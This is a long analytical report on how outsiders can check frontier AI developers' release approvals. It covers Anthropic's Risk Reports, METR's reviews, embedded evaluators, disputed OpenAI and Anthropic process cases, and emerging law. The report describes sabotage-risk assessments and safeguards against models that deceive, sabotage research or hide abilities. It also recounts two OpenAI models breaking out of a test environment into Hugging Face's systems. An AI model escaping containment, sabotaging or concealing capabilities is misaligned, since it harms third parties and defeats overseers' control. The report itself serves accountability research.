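The Future of Life Institute grades companies on both what they promise and what they do. Its experts gave each company one grade per domain and chose their own weights, so no company has a separate mark for saying who decides. That question is one part of one of the four indicators in the "Safety Frameworks" domain. The "Governance & Accountability" domain covers legal structure and whistleblowing instead. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework but still received a D- for safety frameworks, partly because they signed general commitments. The written comments are more useful than the grades on this question. The Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's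 power to override the SAG, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the releases of Opus 5 and Astra.

One of the 100 indicators in the 2023 and 2024 editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index covered how a developer makes release decisions. A company could presumably satisfy it by describing its usual process, which would earn a 2 on the scale used here. The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the researchers had rewritten the indicators and made several harder, so the drop overstates how much companies changed. According to Stanford CRFM's summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

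Zhu's study is the best model for a careful count of sign-off statements, but it also suggests that such a count would be hard. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually. No other person coded the data independently. Three repeat runs by the model agreed closely on whether a change was material, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 to 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). On the harder question of whether the company had announced the change, where all three answers were possible, agreement fell to between 0.76 and 0.80. Anyone grading sign-off statements would have to make similar judgements about vague wording.

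Zhu also found that companies had changed the text of nine framework files while keeping the same web address or version label. Someone checking a sign-off against "version 2" of a framework could therefore be reading a different text from the one in force when the company made its decision.

### Models without a card

Counting cards leaves out any model released without one. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card in April 2025, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published its model card some weeks later. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. More recently, OpenAI covered GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to the Astra card, so counting cards would give one release instead of three.

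These gaps can change the result considerably. Suppose a company releases ten models in a year. Six have a card on launch day, two get one later and two never get one. Only three cards, all published on launch day, name whoever approved the model. The share of cards that name an approver is 50% on launch day and 38% once the late cards are published, but only 30% of the models have a card that names one. A company could also raise its share of cards by not publishing one that fails to name an approver.

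The missing cards are probably not random either. Some would have covered minor models, which is roughly what OpenAI argued about GPT-4.1. Others would have covered models for which a sign-off would have been especially useful. Grok 4, for example, exceeded the cybersecurity thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and xAI dropped those thresholds from the final version in August 2025.

Giving a 0 to a model released without a card would be misleading, because a 0 is for a published conclusion. These models need a separate "no card" category, with the date of publication for cards that arrived late. The count should start from a list of released models, followed by a search for their cards. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) have no published framework, so even a detailed sign-off from one of them could not be checked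 against a published rule.

A list of releases still leaves out models that only a company's own staff use, such as Anthropic's "Model 2". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of such models, either in system cards or in private reports to regulators. Companies can decide to let staff use a model well before its public launch. The Future of Life Institute quotes OpenAI as disclosing that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so someone had allowed that use before the testing was finished.

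## How outsiders can check that the stated process was followed

Suppose a developer writes in a system card that "the officer and the CEO approved this model after reviewing the report". The sentence would earn grade 3, but an outsider has to check five claims to find out whether it is true, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

| Part of the claim | Outside source that could confirm it | What would still be hard to settle |
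|---|---|---|
| The report existed | The published report, or a reviewer who received a private copy | Whether the officers read the same version |
| It was complete | A reviewer who saw the underlying evidence, or a later report that corrects it | Anything the company never noticed |
| The officers saw it | A compliance reviewer with the approval record, or a director who received the papers | Whether they read all of it or a summary |
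| They decided before release | A dated approval record | Whether staff filled in the record afterward |
| They were free to refuse | Directors, staff, and earlier refusals | What would have happened to an officer who said no |

An outsider using public documents can't get past the first row for OpenAI, because OpenAI doesn't publish the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports, so most of what follows is about Anthropic.

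### Dates and later reports

Dates are the easiest thing to check. A reader can compare a decision date with the launch date. Readers usually substitute the card's own date for the decision date, which can show that the stated sequence was impossible but can't confirm that it happened. According to gentic.news, critics of Claude Mythos Preview compared dates this way when they disputed whether Anthropic had published its safety analysis before the first outside users got the model.

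Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy allows a rougher estimate of when a Risk Report was approved. After the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report, they must promptly share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In a formal external review, the reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. If a reviewer published the date they received it, readers could date the approval to within a few weeks.

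Comparing documents can also reveal omissions in an earlier report. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had missed a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company then retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The two officers had apparently approved the earlier rating without this information. They may have followed every step of the process, so the correction is evidence only about whether the report was complete. Such corrections are credible because a company has little reason to invent them, but they come months late and only when the company finds its own mistake.

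### Reviewers with private access

METR has reviewed four of Anthropic's risk assessments. Its *Featured Research*, a dated list of its work, includes the first three, and the fourth came out on 5 November 2026. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

| What METR reviewed | Published | What Anthropic shared | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
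| Pilot sabotage report, summer 2025 | 28 October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and more evidence in writing and in conversation | Agreed with Anthropic's assessment |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 12 March 2026 | Unredacted report and other materials | Evidence generally clear, with more analysis needed in places |
| Automated-research section, February Risk Report | 8 May 2026 | Non-public materials | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
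| Automated-research section, August Risk Report | 5 November 2026 | Private version and extensive internal data | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

These reviews are good evidence that the private reports existed, and they show that a report can change after publication. Anthropic supplied a new version for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on 3 March, three weeks after publishing the earlier one. METR (2026) expected the company to update the public text to match. The May review also exists in two versions, because METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise that report too. A claim that the officers approved a model "after reviewing the report" therefore needs a date or a version number. Version 3.4 has no step for approving a report again after a revision, so readers can't assume that the officers approved the revised text.

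The reviews do little to confirm the sign-off. The first three, by METR, each contain a summary of Anthropic's case, METR's own assessment, and an appendix on how METR worked. Under version 3.4, a formal external review must address whether the report has enough information, how strong the reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees, how to reduce the risks, and whether the redactions are reasonable. The list doesn't include who approved the report or when, so reviewers have no instruction to check. A reviewer who discovered that the RSO had never read the draft could probably publish that, since Anthropic restricts only the disclosure of confidential information.

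The November review is the best example of what private access adds. METR staff worked on it and on a wider assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews. METR staff also saw internal data on computing power and results for unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

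One way to reach Anthropic's automated-research threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. In the public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The CEO and RSO presumably approved the private version, so a reader of the public one would have misjudged how close their decision was.

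METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but disagreed about the threshold. It found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning level. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra as taking the stronger view that Anthropic had already reached the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

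Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model that the company concludes has crossed that threshold and the redactions are significant. So the insiders whose judgement outsiders want to check also make the finding that a compulsory review depends on. The LTBT can ask for a review in other cases.

Redaction is the main weakness of the November work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removals and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating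 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

Outside reviews of other companies are rarer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. METR had more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in its earlier work. A regular exercise of this kind would be a good opportunity to ask Google which "appropriate governance function" approved a given model.

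### The yearly compliance review

Anthropic has promised a yearly third-party review that covers the policy's "main procedural commitments", which surely include approval by the CEO and RSO. A reviewer with the approval records could confirm that a report existed, that the two officers received it, and that they decided before the release.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of any such review or named a reviewer, though a review may have taken place. The policy requires Anthropic to commission the review but does not mention publishing the result. It does expressly require Anthropic to publish Risk Reports and to ask external reviewers for a public written report. The four shortfalls that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 came from its own review of its first year under the policy.

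The published result would need only one page, listing the reviewer's name, the period covered, the number of decisions checked and any exceptions. METR's work can't replace this check because METR examines whether the risk assessment is right, not whether the stated process was followed.

### Staff and directors

Employees are better placed to notice a false sign-off than anyone relying on documents. At least 200 people at Anthropic read the unredacted Risk Report, so someone would probably notice if the company approved one text and published a materially different one. But few of them would know whether the CEO had read the report.

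An employee with doubts can report them internally. Anthropic must investigate, document its findings and protect the person from retaliation. If it finds a real breach with a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board, and it "may" tell the public but doesn't have to. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that lets staff ask informally about a possible violation before reporting it formally. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Whistleblower law adds protections that don't depend on company policy.

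Without figures, outsiders can't tell whether silence from these channels means that nobody saw a breach or that nobody trusted the system. AIWI, a group concerned with whistleblowing at AI companies, wants companies to track the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, and rates of retaliation. It notes that Anthropic informally shared some figures on use of its system during a review with METR, and would like the company to report them regularly. The review is also one case in which an outsider learned something about Anthropic's procedures as well as its models.

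The board and the LTBT receive the officers' decisions with the report, so they could confirm more than almost anyone else. A short public statement from either would support the claims that the report existed and that the officers had decided. Neither body appears to have issued one about a particular model, and the policy doesn't call for one. Directors share responsibility for the company, so their statement would be stronger evidence than management's but still not independent, and a statement from the LTBT would be stronger than one from the directors.

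The most revealing account of an internal decision so far came from a Claude model. Anthropic had it review part of the August Risk Report and published the result. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that the decision to raise a risk level "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing on both sides. The review took 24 minutes, and the model disclosed its conflict of interest at the start. If its account is accurate, people at Anthropic could object, which is some evidence that the officers weren't approving a foregone conclusion. A first-hand account from one of the senior people would be better evidence.

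### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the access of an employee, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match him. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers have usually seen only the final version of a model shortly before launch, while many risks depend on the procedures, controls and norms around it. Testers who arrive that late can't observe how the company reached its decision.

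Anthropic has so far gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, and that it compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors regulators place in large banks.

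The comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat stronger than it is, because a bank can't choose its regulator or send the inspectors home. METR also can't see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The privilege exclusion could matter for sign-offs. If company lawyers drafted an approval memo, or gave advice at the meeting where the officers decided, Anthropic might treat the record as privileged, and METR could be denied the document that proves the claim despite having access to nearly everything else.

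Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the weapons chapter of the August report, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture is also an evaluator, through its AI business Faculty, and Anthropic pays for its work directly. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A report from Accenture that found no problems with Anthropic's process would deserve more scepticism than one from METR.

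OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged. OpenAI called the agreements a first phase and said they fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in late September.

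Neither programme appears to have produced a public finding about who approved a model. METR's November assessment of Anthropic came from an earlier project, which McCandlish described as separate. The evaluators could still settle most of the five parts. An evaluator working in the company's offices can find out whether a report was circulating before a launch and ask its drafters whether the officers sent back questions.

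### Showing the step and showing the decision

Even a complete set of approval records might not reveal much about how the officers decided. Solozobov calls such records compliance evidence and distinguishes them from governance evidence, which must be recorded at the time of the decision and must let others retrace and evaluate that decision.

For example, suppose a bank's fraud-detection model gives a payment a risk score of 0.72, and staff review only payments that score 0.75 or more, so the payment goes through. A log of the score and the rule shows that the bank followed its process. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator also needs to know whether the model scored it correctly and whether 0.75 was a sensible limit for that type of payment, and the log doesn't contain that information.

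For the sign-off claim, the two kinds of evidence would look like this:

| Part of the claim | Shows that the step happened | Lets others reconstruct the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The report existed | A file with a date | The exact version the officers received |
| It was complete | A checklist of required sections | The evidence left out, and the reasons |
| The officers saw it | A record that they opened it | Their questions and the answers they got |
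| They decided before release | Two signatures with dates | Notes made at the time on what they weighed |
| They were free to refuse | A rule giving them the power | The alternatives before them, and any objections |

Nearly everything an outsider can get today belongs in the middle column. METR's reviews extend into the right-hand column in the second row, because its staff saw evidence that the public report omitted.

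Solozobov developed the distinction for automated systems, and a chief executive's decision leaves a messier record. When a person reviews a machine's decision, the log alone can't show whether the review was substantive or a formality. Likewise, two officers' signatures alone can't show whether they debated the decision at length or signed without discussion.

The last row therefore depends mostly on what the companies have done. The best evidence that an officer can refuse is a past refusal. Anthropic kept its "Model 2" inside the company and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so someone at each company was able to say no or wait. Neither company has identified who made the decision, so these cases are weak evidence that the officers named in the frameworks can refuse.

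### Are process statements worth anything?

Sceptics have good reason to doubt sign-off statements, because a company willing to skip a review would probably also be willing to claim that it had held one, and readers couldn't tell the difference. GovAI observes that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so without broader external review it is "grading its own homework". Even a true statement may mean little if the process is weak. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 version of the policy, complains that its protocol for such decisions "isn't much more than CEO and RSO decide" and calls for strong third-party auditing.

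Publishing a specific falsehood is dangerous. If Anthropic invented an approval, the RSO, the drafters and probably some directors would know, and any of them could leave, talk to a journalist or answer a regulator's questions. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business claims, has opened an industry-wide probe into AI developers. The probe isn't known to concern sign-offs, but someone may one day ask for the records. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors could then bring claims over a false statement about how it manages risk.

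Statements about past events also bind a company in a way that promises don't. In February 2026, Anthropic published a new policy that dropped its commitment to pause development. GovAI reports that some people lost trust in the company as a result, but the change alone didn't make the old policy a lie. If a company makes a false claim about what its CEO did on a particular day, changing its policy later won't make the claim true.

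This reply mostly covers whether and when something happened, not how carefully the officers thought. It also does not apply to statements like "we determined", which are almost impossible to disprove, so the sceptics are close to right about most of what companies have published. They are wrong about the Opus 4.5 card, because an employee who knew that the CEO had taken no part in the determination could show that Anthropic's statement was false.

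## Cases where the stated process was broken or disputed

In at least five cases since 2022, people have had grounds to ask whether an AI developer followed its own approval process or safety rules. Anthropic admitted to one, and in the other four, OpenAI or Anthropic disputed the charge or left it unanswered. Nobody found any of the five by noticing that a system card named no decision-maker. The card for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex did contain most of the evidence in its case, but it also included a sign-off statement that would have earned a good grade.

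### Anthropic's review of its first year

When Anthropic replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it listed four ways it had missed "the full letter of its requirements". It had finished a round of evaluations late and left basic techniques out of some tests. Staff had also replaced the policy's placeholder autonomy tasks with tests they considered stronger, though on one reading of the policy Anthropic should have amended the text as well. In one risk area, staff hadn't designed the tests to establish the required safety margin, based on a sixfold increase in scale, and had relied on rough predictions instead.

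Anthropic mostly responded by changing the rules. It extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff wouldn't rush, and it rewrote the ambiguous passage about autonomy tests. It noted in the new policy that it couldn't yet make confident predictions about the margin. It also began tracking the missing techniques systematically. It drew two lessons, that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better.

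Anthropic relaxed a deadline after missing it, which invites suspicion, but a deadline that makes testing worse is a bad one, and the company published the change and the breach together. However, nobody outside the company checked whether its self-reported list of breaches was complete.

None of the four lapses concerned who had approved a model. Staff had recorded the missing techniques in an internal Capability Report, but the public did not know about them.

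### What OpenAI's directors heard about GPT-4

The most serious allegation is that in winter 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Helen Toner, then a director, reportedly learned this later. The allegation comes from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who drew on insider accounts, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt from it.

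OpenAI had not yet issued a safety framework, so outsiders had no published rule to check this against. The committee's approval was an internal requirement, and the directors who were supposed to oversee Altman relied on his statement.

Toner made a broader version of the charge in a May 2024 podcast, after leaving the board. She said Altman had "on multiple occasions" given directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes (Fortune, 2024). Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* also reports her conclusion that the board could hardly know how well those processes were working.

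Three other former insiders gave evidence in May 2026, when a court in California heard Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure:

- Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting...*.
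- Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, criticized the launch of certain ChatGPT test versions in India through the partnership with Microsoft. Courthouse News reports her as saying that this happened without initial safety or board approval.
- Shivon Zilis, a former director, said that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

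These accounts concern different events and differ in strength. Murati's is the most specific, and she gave it under oath, but it is about what Altman told her and doesn't establish that the model skipped the review. In Campbell's account, "board" could mean the directors or the safety committee shared with Microsoft. Zilis described a failure to inform directors, which breaches an approval process only if the directors were supposed to approve the launch.

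The witnesses also had interests. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, and Murati runs a rival AI company. But Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors who removed him to justify their decision more fully. This makes it harder to dismiss her evidence as part of a campaign against him.

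Altman rejects the general charge. He testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer put the directors' accusations to him, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it (Gold and Delouya, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, 2026).

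OpenAI's later directors also defended Altman. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, said in 2024 that he was disappointed Toner kept returning to these issues. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, he and Larry Summers, another director, wrote that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" made it necessary to replace him.

The review's reported conclusion and Toner's account are compatible. The lawyers considered whether safety worries justified removing the chief executive, while Toner's complaint is that he misinformed the board about approvals. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's change from its original non-profit form, so the verdict doesn't settle the matter either. The record of the committee's decisions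 on the three enhancements would probably settle what it approved, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

If Hagey's account is right, directors can be misled about a sign-off almost as easily as the public, so a director's confirmation of an approval is only as reliable as the director's source. If directors received the committee's decisions directly, they wouldn't have to rely on the chief executive's summary. The claim that the committee had approved three features was at least specific enough for a director to check with the committee.

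### The promise to define ASL-4

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define the next level of protection, ASL-4, before any of its models reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy then in force still didn't define ASL-4 as fully as promised.

Anthropic's announcement of the new protections didn't reveal the problem. The company wrote that it had "ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needs the ASL-4 Standard", which is the usual kind of threshold determination. A reader would have had to know the wording of a policy from twenty months earlier to notice that something was missing.

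An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that Anthropic had originally also committed to writing "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the threshold, and that the new policy included none at that level of detail.

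Obsolete also complained that Anthropic had dropped the promise quietly. The main version history didn't flag the change, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed it. The best case for Anthropic is in a reader's comment under the article, which argues that the company had replaced the old promise with a new one, to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards, and had recorded this in the changelog. Anthropic's web page lists the new promise under version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, but doesn't mention that it replaced an older one.

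Anthropic therefore probably didn't breach the policy in force when it released Opus 4. It also had the defence that it was applying ASL-3 as a precaution and hadn't concluded that the model needed it. But the 2023 promise was meant to bind the company in exactly this situation, and the policy no longer included it.

The board approves changes like this one after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also helps choose the directors. Anthropic cited that procedure in its defence. Obsolete questioned whether the trust was working as planned. TIME had reported, citing Anthropic's general counsel and incorporation documents, that the trust would choose three of five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors. Anthropic had not answered a question about this when Obsolete published its article.

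### GPT-5.3-Codex and the safeguards OpenAI said it didn't need

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the company's first model treated as High in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, as Fortune (2026) reported that day. The dispute is about which safeguards a High rating requires.

OpenAI had applied safeguards against misuse by customers. *Cyber Safety* describes how OpenAI trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send risky traffic to a weaker model. The framework also calls for safeguards against the model itself when staff use it widely inside the company, in case it acts deceptively, sabotages research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped these internal safeguards.

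OpenAI told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, that the rule didn't apply. It said the extra safeguards are needed only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy. The company conceded that the framework was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

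A careful reader could have found the issue in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In a note on internal deployment, OpenAI explained that it had "recently realized" the framework could give the impression that any High cyber model needed these safeguards, whatever its autonomy, and stated the narrower meaning it had intended. Just above that note, it made two admissions:

- Its monitoring of internal use ran only after the fact. It therefore couldn't prevent harm in the way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".
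- It had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

OpenAI comes close to conceding the breach in its first admission, if the Midas Project's reading of the rule is correct. Under OpenAI's own reading, the second admission matters more because the exemption depends on a quality that the company couldn't measure well.

The evidence on autonomy in the card is mixed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. In simulated network attacks, the model completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the problems in a test of planning and running multi-stage attacks built by the security company Irregular. The Midas Project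 added that OpenAI's previous model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI may well have always meant the narrower reading, since its worry about a model escaping or sabotaging research makes most sense for a model that can work alone for a long time. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI published this reading in the same document as its first High determination in cybersecurity, when the broader one would have required something it didn't have. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would have had to review a change to the framework, but a clarification in a system card may not count as one, and OpenAI didn't say who adopted the clarification.

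This card is also more informative about sign-off than OpenAI's later ones. OpenAI wrote that an internal report had "informed SAG's finding that these safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risks". That statement earns grade 3 for the safeguards decision and matches the framework. That grade isn't among the 28 counted earlier. Five months later, OpenAI used nearly the same phrase in the GPT-5.6 card but wrote "we" instead of naming the SAG. This strengthens the suspicion, raised by the second-hand account of the GPT-5 card, that OpenAI used to credit the group more often.

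The SAG's finding appears in the card's section on protection against cyber misuse and doesn't cover the safeguards that the Midas Project said were missing. Someone who only searched the card for the committee's name would have rated it well despite this gap. On the disputed point, OpenAI wrote only that "we do not yet have evidence" of long-range autonomy. Its spokesperson later told Nolan that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this. The public therefore learned who had made the decisive judgement from a press comment five days after the release.

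The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. The state attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no authority has publicly ruled on the dispute.

### The models that attacked Hugging Face

The same argument came up again in July, after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said the attack appeared to meet the definition of Critical, the framework's top level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development.

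Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met it on a plain reading. He also gave the best argument against his view. One route to Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind, such as one giving deep control of an operating system.

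The framework has a second route, in which a model devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target after receiving only a general goal. An outsider can't judge from the framework whether the July attack qualifies, because that depends on what instructions the models had and how well defended Hugging Face was.

Johnston's other point is harder to answer. In February, OpenAI argued that the misalignment safeguards were required only for models with long-range autonomy. The models in the July incident reportedly worked on their own for days. So the safeguards appear to have been required under OpenAI's interpretation, at least for the unreleased model, which the company had underestimated and left without its stricter monitoring. If OpenAI had not determined before the attack that the model had long-range autonomy, it may have followed its rule as written, but the rule's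 effectiveness then depended on how well the substitute tests measured autonomy.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the Critical threshold. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", and promised a technical report. This is a rare public mention of the board committee acting on a particular event, although the review concerned an incident, not a release. OpenAI made its first Critical determination, for Astra, more than five weeks after the article.

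Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) later described emails in which staff worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The report doesn't establish whether the people who authorized the tests had seen those emails. If they had, their decision looks much worse than an honest underestimate.

International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) reported on a Senate investigation of OpenAI in September. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on its models until independent oversight existed. Neither effort appears to have led to a public finding on who approved the July tests, though Senate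 investigators could request the records.

### How each case came out

| Case | How it became known | Could the card alone have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 lapses | The company's own review | Only if it gave the dates and methods of the tests |
| GPT-4 approvals | Insiders, a former director, sworn testimony | No, because Altman made the claim privately to directors |
| Anthropic's ASL-4 promise | A reporter compared old and new policies | No, because the promise was in an earlier policy |
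| GPT-5.3-Codex | A watchdog compared the release with the framework | Largely, from OpenAI's note on internal deployment |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI disclosed it, and critics compared it with the framework | No, because the attack was a later event and one model had no card |

Only the GPT-4 dispute is mainly about whether an approval took place. The others are about what a rule required, or whether a company could change it. The usual sign-off statement wouldn't have settled them, because both sides could agree that the SAG had met and still disagree about what it was supposed to check. In these cases, it would be more useful to disclose who decided how to interpret the rule, and when.

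The GPT-5.3-Codex card suggests a way to find such decisions. Besides committees and job titles, a reader can search for words like "ambiguous", "intended" and "clarify", which companies use when they explain that a rule means less than it seems to. The passage may be far from anything about approval. In this card it came near the end, after the long account of safeguards against misuse.

Published rules also seem to bring disputes out faster. The press reported The Midas Project's allegation within five days of the GPT-5.3-Codex release, and experts were applying the framework's definition of Critical to the Hugging Face models in the same month as the attack. The claim about GPT-4's approvals dates from winter 2022, but with no published rule, establishing the truth depended on people who had been present and were willing to talk. Toner spoke publicly about inaccurate safety information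 in 2024, and sworn testimony about approvals came only in 2026, in a lawsuit about something else.

Some departures are hard to detect even when the rule is published. Obsolete cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days. Readers can't see such a change in a card that lists results without the start and end dates of testing, and a shorter test isn't necessarily a breach. OpenAI might have automated much of the work, or it might have been in a hurry.

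Three of the five cases involve OpenAI and two involve Anthropic, but this is poor evidence about which developers break their rules most often. Anthropic disclosed its 2024 lapses voluntarily, and much of the detail about OpenAI came out because a co-founder sued it.

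## What the law requires developers to record and disclose

The rules now in force in California and the European Union do not require a developer to tell the public who approved a model. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework or for lying about having followed it. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must describe to a regulator how they decided to go ahead with a model. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly outside audits, which could show whether the people responsible under a framework carried out their duties.

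### California: follow your own framework

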